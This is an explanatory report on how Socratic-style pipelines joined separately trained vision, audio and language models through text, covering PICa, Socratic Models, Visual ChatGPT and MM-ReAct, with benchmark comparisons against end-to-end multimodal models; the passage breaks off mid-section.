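# The rise and displacement of Socratic-style multimodal pipelines, 2022 to 2025

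## What is a Socratic-style pipeline, and what was the alternative?

A Socratic-style pipeline is an AI system that connects separately trained models through written text, usually without further training to make them work together. One model describes an image or sound in words, and a language model reasons over the description. Researchers built many such systems between 2021 and 2023, when most language models accepted only text. The name comes from *Socratic Models* (2022), by Zeng, Attarian and colleagues at Google, who likened the exchange between models to the Socratic method of question and answer. The alternative, which general assistants later adopted, is an end-to-end multimodal model, whose language part receives the image or sound as numbers instead of a written description.

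### One photograph, two routes

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, used a two-stage pipeline called PICa to answer questions about pictures. First, a captioner, a network that writes a sentence about a picture, described the image. Then GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, received the caption and the question and produced an answer. A large language model is a network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it picks up a good deal of general knowledge in the process. In one example, the question was what colour a snowboarder's jacket was. The captioner wrote "A man flying through the air while riding a snowboard", and GPT-3 answered "black", though the jacket was red. The caption didn't mention colour, so GPT-3 could only guess a likely one.

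An end-to-end model first passes the photograph through an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and training arranges these lists so that similar things get similar numbers. Language models already convert every token of text into an embedding, so the photograph's embeddings can sit in the same sequence as the question's, and the model predicts its answer from both. Getting the answer "red" depends on the encoder preserving the colour of the jacket, which it may fail to do, but the colour does not have to appear in a one-sentence summary written before anyone asked about it.

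Pipelines could also get text from tools other than captioners. Optical character recognition (OCR) software transcribes the text visible in an image, and an object detector lists the objects it finds, with their coordinates. CLIP, an OpenAI model that many pipelines used, does not generate text on its own. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings of the N true matches and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) for embeddings u and v, reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction.

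CLIP scores how well any text fits any image. To get words from it, a developer supplies a long list of candidate labels and keeps those with the highest scores, as Zeng and colleagues did. A pipeline can therefore use embeddings internally and still be Socratic-style, because only the chosen words pass to the next model.

The remaining element is prompting, which means putting instructions and worked examples into a language model's input without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. PICa's prompt contained a fixed instruction to answer from the context, then up to 16 worked examples, each with a caption, a question and an answer, and finally the new caption and question. In one case, the caption described people with umbrellas in a parking lot as it snowed, and the question was the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen. GPT-3 answered 32 degrees, using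 its own knowledge and needing nothing from the picture beyond what the caption described.

### The text interface and the vector interface

The two routes differ in what one model passes to another. A text interface passes only text, such as sentences, coordinates and file names. A vector interface passes lists of numbers learned in training, which people cannot read directly. People can read the text, but a caption may still be false or, as with the snowboarder, incomplete.

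An early vector interface came from DeepMind. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, took a language model of 7 billion parameters (another word for weights), froze it, and trained an image encoder to feed it. The encoder turned each image x into a short sequence of embeddings i₁, …, iₙ, each the same length as a word embedding. Two per image worked best. They trained the encoder on captioned images to maximise

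log p(y | x) = Σₗ log p(yₗ | i₁, …, iₙ, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁),

that is, to make each token yₗ of the true caption as probable as possible given the image embeddings and the caption so far. The language model's weights never changed, but the error signal passed backwards through it to the encoder. In this way the encoder learned which numbers led this particular language model to the right words. Shown an aeroplane and asked who had invented it, the combined system, called Frozen, could name the Wright brothers, a fact that came from the language model's text.

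PICa's captioner had no such feedback. It had learned from captions that people wrote for other purposes, and a wrong answer about a jacket did not change its later captions. This lack of feedback seems at least as important as the difference between words and numbers. A vector interface can also carry little information (two embeddings is not much for a photograph), but training can adapt it to what the language model needs.

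The same choice arises with sound. A developer can give the model a transcript of speech or numbers computed from the audio. Google's *Gemini* (2023) cites the nuances typically lost in turning audio into text as a reason for the second approach.

### Adapter models and the meanings of "native"

Frozen was an adapter model, an end-to-end multimodal model that connects a trained encoder to a trained language model, usually through a small extra network. Frozen's encoder was trained while being connected to the language model, but most later adapter models started with a trained encoder. Flamingo, also from DeepMind, took up the approach in 2022. By 2025 this was the usual design. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as having converged on a pre-trained vision encoder, a light connecting layer and a large language model.

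A natively multimodal model, by contrast, is trained on several kinds of data together from the start. This report uses "native" in that sense, although the literature also uses the word for at least three other things.

The strictest definition of a native multimodal model comes from *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), which requires training from scratch on all kinds of data at once, without any pre-trained language model or vision encoder. A model can meet this definition and still have a separate image encoder, as long as the encoder is trained from scratch with everything else. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, some with such an encoder and some without, and found no inherent advantage in having one. *More Than Seeing* (2026) uses the same definition.

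Google uses "natively multimodal" a little more loosely. It applies the term to its Gemini models because it trained them jointly on text, images, audio and video, but a separate speech model produces the audio features they receive. Google also writes that the models "natively" output images, which describes their output rather than how their training began. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model trained end-to-end across text, vision and audio, with one network processing all inputs and outputs. OpenAI has not disclosed whether that training started from an existing language model, so GPT-4o is end-to-end but may not be native in the training sense.

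Other researchers use "native" to describe an architecture. Diao and colleagues call a model native if it has no separate vision encoder. Their own model, NEO, meets that definition but would fail the strict one, because they built it on Qwen3, an existing language model. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) also uses "native" to mean encoder-free, and lists Fuyu-8B and Gemma4-12B as examples.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines native models by how deeply the kinds of data mix inside the network. It excludes designs that merely project an encoder's output into a language model, such as LLaVA, but includes models with separate encoders if the features enter a joint backbone. It lists Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 as native, while Diao and colleagues name the Qwen-VL and InternVL families as leading examples of the modular design that native models are supposed to replace.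 Calling a model "native" is therefore not very informative unless the writer specifies the definition.

These disputes don't affect the contrast with pipelines, because adapter models and natively multimodal models both pass numbers, rather than a text description, to the part that handles language.

### Why join models without training them?

Captions were appealing largely because access to language models was limited, even though a vector interface can carry what a caption leaves out. In 2022 the strongest language models were available through an API, a service through which a customer sends text to the maker's computers and gets text back. A system like Frozen has to insert image embeddings into the language model and pass error signals back through its layers, and GPT-3's API let outsiders do neither. Yang and colleagues remarked that they could not even analyse GPT-3's behaviour in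 depth, because they had no access to the raw model. Outsiders could send only text until makers began to accept images, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Training a large model would have been expensive even for researchers who had its weights. Yang and colleagues said they converted images to text because fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further for a new purpose) was expensive. Zeng and colleagues said the same of models above 100 billion parameters, citing both data collection and computing. They also worried that fine-tuning could make a model less general.

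Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had evidence for that worry. On VQAv2, a standard test of answering questions about photographs, Frozen scored 38.2% after four worked examples. When they let the language model's weights change too, the score fell to 29.2%. When they trained the whole system from scratch, it was zero. They attributed the damage from fine-tuning to having only about three million captioned images, far less data than the text the language model had learned from. Joint training can work, but it needed more data than that. Four years later, Shukor and colleagues drew on image-caption collections that held three billion pairs.

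The available training data was limited in variety as well as quantity. Captioned images teach a network to match pictures with short descriptions, but they contain little of what Zeng and colleagues found in the training text of language models, such as spreadsheets, exam questions and computer code. Hardly any paired training data existed for many of the uses the researchers had in mind, including robots and questions about first-person video. A pipeline got around this by combining what a vision model had learned from images with what a language model had learned from text, so no dataset had to cover both.

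Prompting then made it easier to join models, since a new application took a new template and some ordinary programming. In the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models*, Microsoft researchers Li, Gan and colleagues (2023) compared "chaining" tools with a language model to training one model end-to-end, and credited chaining with fast development at low cost. They also noted that, without training, the system may call the wrong tool, a weak tool may feed noise to the language model, and developers have few ways to improve the system as a whole.

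The argument for Socratic-style pipelines depended on closed models, expensive training and missing data, all conditions in 2022 that could change. Zeng and colleagues expected joint training to remain the preferred method wherever data was abundant, and offered their approach for cases where data was scarce or costly.

### What PICa could and could not answer

PICa provides an early measure of the benefits of this trade-off. *GeReA* (2024), a later paper on the same kind of task, calls it the pioneering study. Yang and colleagues present PICa as the first use of GPT-3 for a multimodal task, and they tested it on two sets of questions. OK-VQA has 14,055 questions that require knowledge from outside the picture, like the one about snow. VQAv2 asks mostly about what is in the picture, like the one about the jacket.

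| System | What the answering model receives | OK-VQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervised system in the comparison | Learned vectors | 39.4% | 73.8% |
| Frozen, 4 worked examples | Two embeddings per image | 12.6% | 38.2% |
| PICa, 16 worked examples | Machine-written caption and tags | 48.0% | 56.1% |
| PICa, 16 worked examples | Five human-written captions | 53.3% | 59.7% |

On OK-VQA, the pipeline beat a system trained on the full training set by 8.6 points, using 16 examples in each prompt and no training of GPT-3. The same method still scored 30.1% with an empty string in place of the caption, so GPT-3 could answer a good share of the questions from their wording and from similar examples, with little help from the image.

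The large gap between PICa and Frozen is also weaker evidence for text over vectors than it looks. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Frozen's language model had 7 billion, and size mattered a great deal. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues used a language model with 400 million parameters instead, Frozen's score dropped from 12.6% to 6.6%. A fairer reading is that text let Yang and colleagues use a much stronger language model, and that on questions of knowledge this outweighed whatever the captions lost.

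On VQAv2, however, PICa finished almost 18 points behind the supervised system. Better captions helped little, since even five human-written ones per image raised its score only to 59.7%. People also do much worse with captions than with images, and GPT-3 was already close to human accuracy from captions. Yang and colleagues cite human scores of 40.8% from the question alone, 57.5% with a caption as well, and 83.3% with the image.

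Its individual answers show why it did as well as it did. It gave the right colour for a refrigerator because the caption happened to mention silver, and for some bedroom walls because bedroom walls are usually white. It gave wrong answers about the snowboarder's jacket and the number of giraffes in a picture.

Later work tried to fix this while keeping the text interface. According to *GeReA*, a system called Prophet added candidate answers to the prompt, and another, PnP-VQA, tailored its captions to the question. Yang and colleagues had instead expected that tuning a vision encoder end-to-end would help with questions about visual detail.

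## How did Socratic Models combine vision, sound and language?

PICa passed text in one direction, from a captioner to GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues extended the idea to any number of models, which could exchange text in both directions. They define a Socratic Model as a computation graph, a set of nodes joined by links called edges. Each node is a trained model or an outside service such as web search, and each edge carries language from one node to the next. If a model doesn't produce text, ordinary code in its node converts the output into words. A programmer fixes the order of the calls and writes the prompt templates, with blanks for text from other models.

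The main components were GPT-3 for language, CLIP for images, and two audio systems: Google's speech recognition service and Wav2CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a sound clip. Zeng and colleagues used all of them without modification. They could run every experiment on one machine with a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor because GPT-3 and the speech recogniser ran on their makers' computers.

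### From a photograph to a caption

The captioning system uses CLIP to score the photograph against every label in four fixed lists: 365 kinds of place, a large set of object names, four image types (photo, cartoon, sketch and painting) and six phrases for the number of people, from "are no people" to "are many people". The program then copies the highest-scoring labels into a prompt template. The prompt opens with "I am an intelligent image captioning bot", gives the image type and the number of people, lists three places where the photo might have been taken and some objects that might be in it, and asks for a short caption.

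GPT-3 then completes this prompt 20 times. Zeng and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to about 0.9 so that the captions would differ. Finally, CLIP scores all 20 captions against the photograph and the program returns the best match. In the paper's notation the whole procedure is

caption = f³(f²(f¹(image))),

where f¹ and f³ are both CLIP and f² is GPT-3.

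PICa had no equivalent of the last step, so nothing compared GPT-3's answer with the picture. In Socratic Models, CLIP can reject a caption that mentions something the photograph doesn't show, but it can't add missing details. If none of the 20 captions gives the colour of a shirt, the final one won't either. Choosing one caption out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the image, little more than the answers to four yes-or-no questions.

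For a photograph of a table by a window, the system wrote "This image shows an inviting dining space with plenty of natural light." ClipCap, a model trained for captioning, wrote "A wooden table sitting in front of a window." The first caption is livelier, but it came from a prompt for a "creative" caption. For the scored tests, Zeng and colleagues prompted for a "likely" caption instead, because captions score higher when they resemble what most people would write.

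### What CIDEr measures

That score is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed to measure how closely a caption matches the consensus of several human-written ones. It first reduces words to their stems, then lists every phrase of one to four words in each caption. Each phrase k gets a weight:

gₖ = (share of the caption's phrases that are k) × log(number of images / number of images whose human captions contain k).

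The second factor gives little weight to phrases such as "sitting on a" that appear in captions for many images. For each phrase length, CIDEr lists the weights for each caption and takes the cosine similarity between the machine caption's list and each human caption's list. It averages these similarities over the human captions and then over the four phrase lengths. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which set up a standard test for captioning, uses a variant called CIDEr-D that adds safeguards against captions written to game the score. Reported scores can go well above 100, so they are not percentages.

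A caption can therefore be accurate and still score badly. Most people described one picture as a cow standing in a field, but one person wrote that a horned creature was getting his picture taken. That caption shares hardly any phrases with the others. Vedantam and colleagues observed that the captions people like best are often not the most typical ones.

### The results on COCO

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, each with several captions written by people. Zeng and colleagues tested their system on 100 random images from its test set. They kept the sample small because of the cost. With 20 candidate captions per image, one run cost about $150 in GPT-3 fees, so the usual test set of 5,000 images would have cost about $7,500.

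| System | How the image influences the language model | Use of COCO training captions | CIDEr, 100 images | CIDEr, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | CLIP scores alter GPT-2's internal values | None | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Socratic Models, zero-shot | Words in the prompt, then CLIP's choice | None | 44.5 | not run |
| MAGIC | Similarity to the image guides word choice | Captions without their images | 56.2 | 49.3 |
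| Socratic Models, three examples | Words in the prompt, then CLIP's choice | Three captions in the prompt | 76.3 | not run |
| ClipCap | Learned vectors | Captions with their images | 152.4 | 113.1 |

"Zero-shot" means the system had no worked examples and no training for the task. Among systems that had seen no COCO captions, the Socratic one scored more than twice as high as ZeroCap, the previous best. ZeroCap also joins CLIP to a language model without training, but not through text. In *ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021), CLIP scored up to 512 possible next tokens at every point in the sentence. The program then adjusted the values GPT-2 had stored about the sentence so far, in five small steps, to make tokens that suited the image more probable. The adjustment also kept GPT-2 close to its usual predictions so that the sentence stayed grammatical.

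The gap between 18.0 and 44.5 could come from using words instead of internal adjustments, from using a stronger language model, or from both. Tewel and colleagues used GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, because they had no access to GPT-3. The comparison between PICa and Frozen has the same limitation.

ZeroCap's low score also partly reflects its style. Its captions used 8,681 different words, while the most varied trained system in the same comparison used 2,464. When Tewel and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image, ZeroCap beat all of those trained systems, although this test favours ZeroCap because it optimises CLIP's score.

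The three-example result shows most clearly how much style matters. When Zeng and colleagues added three random captions from the training set to the prompt, CIDEr rose from 44.5 to 76.3. Those captions contained no information about the test images, but they could show GPT-3 how COCO's annotators write. The gain took the system past MAGIC, which *Language Models Can See* (2022) presents as a way to steer a language model with an image as it generates text. MAGIC needs no image-caption pairs, but its language model had trained on the text of COCO's captions.

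ClipCap still scored twice as high. *ClipCap* (2021) uses a vector interface much like Frozen's: a small trained network converts CLIP's embedding of the image into several embeddings that GPT-2 reads before the caption. ClipCap had learned both the annotators' style and which visual details they tend to mention, so the gap reflects more than the information lost by putting the image into words. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because ClipCap scored 152.4 on these 100 images but 113.1 on the full test set. Zeng and colleagues call the two sets of results comparable, which is fair for ZeroCap and MAGIC but generous for ClipCap. Part of the shift may come from CIDEr's weights, which depend on the images in the test. With a sample this small, the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps, and the 12-point difference between MAGIC and the zero-shot Socratic system doesn't prove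 much.

Zeng and colleagues also found that their system's captions often missed attributes such as the colour of a shirt, facial expressions, and the relative positions of objects. They traced this to the vision side, which recognised the general kind of scene better than its details, and suggested adding object detectors or combining several captioners. When the ICLR machine learning conference accepted the paper in 2023, they wrote a new abstract, in which they presented the results as stronger baselines for systems without extra training and said that their analysis also showed the limits of such systems.

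### Captions that need an article

A language model can contribute more when the right caption depends on information outside the picture. In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) collected 96,918 Wikipedia images with their surrounding text and distinguished descriptions from captions. A description replaces the image for someone who can't see it, while a caption adds information for someone who can. One photograph in the article on bananas has the description "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas" and a caption identifying Cavendish bananas as the main commercial variety.

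For this test, Zeng and colleagues added the article text to the prompt alongside CLIP's list of objects and dropped the final round of CLIP scoring. On 9,691 test images, their system reached a CIDEr score of 38.9 for captions, compared with 11.3 for an earlier model that Kreiss and colleagues had trained on 77,534 examples. The lead was smaller for descriptions, at 22.6 compared with 17.4.

That pattern fits the data, because proper names make up more than 26% of the words in Concadia's captions, according to Kreiss and colleagues. Those names often appear in the article but never in a list of object categories. The better caption score therefore mostly reflects how well GPT-3 used the article, and GPT-3 scored slightly higher, 40.1, when the prompt contained nothing from the image. A better description of the image could still help a great deal. When Zeng and colleagues also gave GPT-3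 the human-written description, the caption score rose to 93.8. They took this as an upper bound on what the system could achieve with an accurate vision model, though a Wikipedia editor's description may also contain names and facts that no model could see in the image.

### Matching a video to a caption by sight and speech

In video-to-text retrieval, a system receives a video and must find one of its captions among those of the whole test set. The standard measure is R@1 ("recall at rank 1"), the percentage of videos for which the system ranks a correct caption first. Zeng and colleagues used MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 short videos, of which 2,990 are for testing. Each video has 20 human-written captions, any of which counts as correct.

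*Socratic Models* started from a video retrieval method that used no language model. In *A Straightforward Framework For Video Retrieval Using CLIP*, Portillo-Quintero, Ortiz-Bayliss and Terashima-Marín (2021) embedded every frame with CLIP, averaged the embeddings, and ranked captions by their cosine similarity to the average. The method reached an R@1 of 40.3%. Among its worst failures, they found captions such as "a family is having a conversation", which mainly describe what someone would hear.

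Zeng and colleagues added the missing speech. Google's service transcribed the soundtrack, and GPT-3 turned the transcript into a short video caption. RoBERTa, a smaller language model, then converted that summary and each candidate caption into embeddings. The final score for a caption is a product:

score = [CLIP(caption) · CLIP(video)] × [RoBERTa(caption) · RoBERTa(summary)],

where each dot stands for cosine similarity. Suppose that two captions fit the frames equally well, with a similarity of 0.3, and that one describes a person explaining something while the other mentions importing music to an iPod. If the speech is about iPods, their similarities to the summary might be 0.4 and 0.8. The products are then 0.12 and 0.24, and the more specific caption wins.

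In this system, text passes from the speech recogniser to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to RoBERTa. GPT-3 receives nothing about the pictures, and the program combines the visual and speech evidence only by multiplying two numbers. This links them much more loosely than in the captioning system, but it allowed the visual half to stay exactly as Portillo-Quintero and colleagues had built it, so any change in the results had to come from the speech.

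R@1 rose from 40.3% to 44.7%, a record for systems not trained on MSR-VTT. The improvement came entirely from the 1,007 of 2,990 videos with transcripts of at least 100 characters, where R@1 rose from 41.5% to 54.9%. For the rest, which had shorter transcripts or no sound, the program used the CLIP score alone. Across all videos, the share with a correct caption in the top ten barely changed, from 79.2% to 80.0%, so speech mainly helped to choose among captions that CLIP had already ranked near the top.

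CLIP2Video, the best system trained on MSR-VTT, reached 54.6% on the full test set using only the pictures. Zeng and colleagues point out that their 54.9% is nearly equal, assuming that videos with and without much speech are equally hard to match by sight. That assumption seems roughly right, since the CLIP-only scores were close, at 41.5% and 40.3%. On the full test set, however, CLIP2Video led by almost ten points.

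R@1 also depends on which captions count as correct. On a popular subset of 1,000 videos, the method of Portillo-Quintero and colleagues scored 27.2% when only one randomly chosen caption per video counted. When Zeng and colleagues counted all 20 captions, the same method scored 58.0%. Adding speech raised the score to 60.7%.

### Video as something to read

The paper's most ambitious use of text was for long first-person videos, such as a recording of someone's day. Zeng and colleagues converted the video into a "language-based world-state history", a timestamped written log, and then asked GPT-3 questions about the log. This turned video question answering into reading comprehension, which language models already did well.

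Each log entry took several exchanges between CLIP and GPT-3. CLIP picked likely places and objects from fixed lists, as in captioning. GPT-3 used these to propose activities, CLIP ranked them by how well they matched the frame, and GPT-3 wrote a one-sentence summary. Zeng and colleagues found GPT-3's proposals more useful than existing lists of activities, most of which describe videos filmed from a third-person viewpoint. Given a front porch, a package and a door, GPT-3 could propose "receiving a package", a common event missing from most such lists. When someone later asked why they had gone to the front porch, the system could answer that they went to receive a package.

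The log had to fit into GPT-3's prompt, so the program couldn't describe every frame. One option was to sample frames at regular intervals, which could skip brief events such as adding salt to a pot. The other was to search for relevant frames. GPT-3 reduced "did I drink coffee today?" to "drink coffee", and CLIP found the frames that best matched the phrase. Searching worked poorly when the answer was in frames that didn't match the phrase. For "why was I chopping wood today?", it returned frames of chopping wood and missed the campfire that came later.

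Errors in the text also carried forward. CLIP once wrongly detected a hamster on a staircase, and when asked whom the wearer had interacted with, the system's answer was "woman, hamster". GPT-3 could sometimes correct such mistakes. Given a prompt that listed a nursing home, a landfill and a living room as possible places, along with wine and a woman, it inferred that the wearer was enjoying a glass of wine with a friend or loved one. But it did this by favouring plausible interpretations, and Zeng and colleagues warned that this could also remove real but unusual events from the log.

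Zeng and colleagues also tried to include sounds other than speech. For the staircase scene, GPT-3 suggested five sounds that might accompany it, and Wav2CLIP correctly ranked footsteps highest, although piano music covered most of the soundtrack. The new summary mentioned the footsteps and no longer mentioned the hamster. But Wav2CLIP was less reliable on other clips. Its training had matched sounds to what was visible at the same moment, so it learned little about things that are heard but not seen. The researchers left Wav2CLIP out of the logs for their other demonstrations.

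All of this evidence comes from examples. Zeng and colleagues published no accuracy figures for questions about first-person video, and they said the main bottleneck was how complete and correct the log was. They also said that language helps even non-experts interpret such a system's behaviour.

Socratic Models evaluated one part of this system, the choice of vision model, without human labels. It paired each of five versions of CLIP with a weaker version of GPT-3 and compared the resulting summaries with those from a reference pair that used a stronger version of GPT-3. A good vision model was expected to make up for some of the language model's weakness. Versions of CLIP that were better at classifying images tended to produce summaries closer to the reference, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. These correlations are modest and come from only five models, but the test does show that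 the vision model could be replaced without retraining anything else.

### A recipe assistant and a robot

In most of these systems, a programmer decided in advance which model would run next. A cooking assistant let the language model influence that choice. The prompt instructed the model to write "(image)" before any reply that would be clearer with a picture. When that marker appeared, a program looked for a video of the recipe and used CLIP to find a matching frame. If a user asked to see what stiff peaks look like, the assistant could describe the egg whites and show a frame from the video.

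The robot demonstration used a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls. An object detector called ViLD listed what was on the table, and GPT-3 received the list along with an instruction, such as to sort the blocks into bowls of the same colour. GPT-3 then generated steps in a simple code, such as `robot.pick_and_place("red block", "red bowl")`. The program turned each step into a fixed sentence for a separately trained control model, which moved the arm. Zeng and colleagues preferred code to free text because GPT-3's free text sometimes contained phrases that were not in the control model's training data.

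Getting the models to work together took some adjustment. The system worked best with an overhead camera and only four colours, and ViLD recognised the objects more reliably when the researchers called the blocks "boxes" and the bowls "circles", which is how they looked from above.

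## How did Visual ChatGPT, MM-ReAct and HuggingGPT let a language model direct other models?

The cooking assistant in Socratic Models could request a picture by writing a marker, but a programmer had fixed almost everything else about the order of model calls. Visual ChatGPT, MM-ReAct and HuggingGPT, all from March 2023 and all involving researchers at Microsoft, let the language model decide instead. Each gave an OpenAI language model a written list of other models, from which it chose the ones to call for each request. A language model in this role is a controller, and the specialised models it calls are experts.

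Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) had made the same change a few months earlier in *Visual Programming*. Their system, VisProg, works out a new combination of models for each instruction, which helps with requests that no programmer has foreseen. A captioning script can't add up the totals on four receipts, so a developer would have to write another script for that. With a controller, the developer describes each expert once and the language model works out the sequence. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) calls this "delegated perception" and describes it as the earliest and most modular approach.

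### The ReAct loop

MM-ReAct takes its name and its method from ReAct, and Visual ChatGPT's prompts follow much the same pattern. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model alternate between reasoning in words and using a tool, which in their first tests was a simple Wikipedia search. At step t, the model's context is everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

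where each a is an action and each o is an observation, the text that came back. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of allowed actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An output from L is a "thought". It does nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, so its only effect is to lengthen the context: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought). An action from A, such as a search, does bring back an observation, which also joins the context. The model then produces its next thought or action from the longer text. It picks up the format from between one and six worked examples in the prompt.

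The evidence that thoughts help was mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM model scored 25.7% with actions alone, 27.4% with thoughts and actions, and 29.4% with thoughts alone. On FEVER, a test of checking claims, the scores in the same order were 58.9%, 60.9% and 56.3%. Looking things up did reduce invention. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures Yao and colleagues examined when the model used thoughts alone, and for none when it used both thoughts and actions. But combining them introduced a new failure, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

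ReAct's largest gain was in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined such tasks and attributed ReAct's performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. For the multimodal pipelines, ReAct's more dependable benefit was probably its format, which let a text-only model call a tool, read the result and continue.

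### Visual ChatGPT

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, built a system in which people could upload pictures, ask about them and have them edited. The controller was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that the paper refers to as ChatGPT and that accepted only text. A program called the Prompt Manager turned everything else into text for it. With the indices left out, each call has the form

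next output = ChatGPT(M(P), M(F), M(H), M(Q), M(R), M(latest result)),

where M is the Prompt Manager. P is a set of general rules, F the descriptions of the experts, H the earlier conversation, Q the user's request, and R the steps already taken for that request. After an expert runs, the program adds the result and calls ChatGPT again, until ChatGPT writes a final reply.

Wu and colleagues count 22 visual models, although several share a network and one is a conventional edge-detection algorithm. Sixteen of them form eight pairs. In each pair, one model reduces a picture to something simpler, such as its edges, its depth or a person's pose, and the other generates a new picture from that and a text description. Three more remove objects, replace objects or change a picture's style, and one generates a picture from text alone. The last two, a captioner and a question-answering model, return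 text about a picture, while the other 20 return the name of an image file.

For each tool, the Prompt Manager gives ChatGPT a name, a description of when to use it, the format of its input and output, and sometimes an example. Wu and colleagues tested these parts by removing them one at a time in sample conversations. Without a name, ChatGPT guessed repeatedly until it found a real tool or caused an error. Without a clear description of when to use each tool, it replaced an object when the user wanted a change of style. Without the input format, it supplied the wrong parameters. ChatGPT could still use the tools without the example.

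Since ChatGPT never received the pictures, it had to track them by name. The Prompt Manager saved each upload under a unique random name and added an invented exchange to the conversation, in which the user gave the file name and the assistant confirmed receiving it. Each later picture got a name with four parts: its own identifier, the operation that made it, the identifier of the picture it came from, and the name of the original. For example, `image/ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png` is an edge drawing, ui3c, made from o0ec, whose original name was nji9dcgf. ChatGPT could therefore tell from the name what kind of picture a file contained and where it had come from.

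A language model given an image's file name can still make up a plausible description of the picture. To prevent this, the Prompt Manager added a reminder to every user message that the model must use tools to observe images, and ended it with "Thought: Do I need to use a tool?" so that ChatGPT's output would begin with an answer to that question. The fixed wording also made the answer easier for the program to parse with a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. In a sample conversation without the forced question, ChatGPT skipped the tools and the program took its whole output as the final reply. The prompt ended with "Thought:" again after each expert finished, so ChatGPT had to decide at every step whether to use another tool.

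### From a yellow flower to a red cartoon

In the paper's main example, a user uploads a photograph of a yellow flower. The user asks for a red flower based on the photograph's predicted depth, and then for a cartoon version of it. A depth map is an image that records roughly how far away each part of a scene is. With short file names made up for illustration, the run looks like this:

| Step | Expert | What ChatGPT sends | What comes back |
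|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depth estimator | `f0.png` | `d1_depth-of_f0_f0.png` |
| 2 | Depth-to-image generator | `d1_depth-of_f0_f0.png`, "red flower" | `r2_generated-from_d1_f0.png` |
| 3 | Style changer | `r2_generated-from_d1_f0.png`, "make it a cartoon" | `c3_cartoon-of_r2_f0.png` |

ChatGPT then concludes that it needs no more tools and gives the user the last file.

Only text passes through ChatGPT here, but the text doesn't have to describe the flower's shape, because the second expert reads the full depth map directly from its file. A text interface with file names can therefore work well for editing, where the main job is to send the right picture to the right tool.

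The controller still can't directly tell whether the result is good. If the generator produced a blue flower instead of a red one, the file name would look the same. ChatGPT could call the question-answering model to check, but the design doesn't require it to, and Wu and colleagues left automatic checking for future work.

### MM-ReAct

*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) focused on understanding pictures, which makes the content of the text more important. Zhengyuan Yang had also led the work on PICa, and MM-REACT addressed one of PICa's main weaknesses by letting the controller request more information about a picture after reading the question. The controller was gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Most of the experts were Microsoft's commercial vision services, including captioners, an object tagger, OCR, and recognisers for celebrities and receipts. MM-REACT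 also included web search and a mathematics tool.

As in Visual ChatGPT, a file path stands in for each image. ChatGPT can't learn anything about the picture from the path, but it can copy the path into a request to tell the program which picture to use. Each round then has four steps:

1. In the *thought*, ChatGPT writes what it has worked out or why it needs help.
2. In the *action request*, it writes a sentence that begins with the watchword "Assistant," and includes the file path, such as "Assistant, what objects are there in the image?"
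3. In the *action execution*, a program finds the watchword with a regular expression, extracts the path and the kind of help needed, and runs the matching experts.
4. In the *observation*, the program converts the experts' output to text and adds it to the conversation, and ChatGPT either starts another round or answers the user.

If the watchword doesn't appear, the program treats what ChatGPT wrote as its reply to the user. ChatGPT learns this convention from the prompt, which describes each expert and includes a few sample dialogues.

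One of the paper's examples is a two-part comic. ChatGPT first identifies the input only as an image and requests a list of the objects in it. The program runs an image captioner, a second captioner that describes separate regions, an object tagger and a face detector. Their output includes a caption about a cartoon of a man and a woman, and tags such as "text" and "comic", so ChatGPT tells the user that the image is probably a comic. When the user asks about any writing in it, ChatGPT requests OCR for the same file path and gets the words.

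The second look also returned only text, and some of the comic's meaning was missing. The comic uses the words "BEFORE" and "NOW" to contrast two situations. Someone who felt ill and needed "the test" used to be asked about pregnancy, and is now asked about the coronavirus. The OCR output listed the words without matching each question to its half of the comic, and ChatGPT described a single conversation in which one person asks both questions. When asked why the comic was funny, ChatGPT suggested the situation, the characters or the dialogue, but did not mention the contrast.

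Some outputs need more conversion than a caption does. An object detector draws a rectangle around each object, so MM-ReAct writes the rectangle as

`<object name, x1, y1, x2, y2>`,

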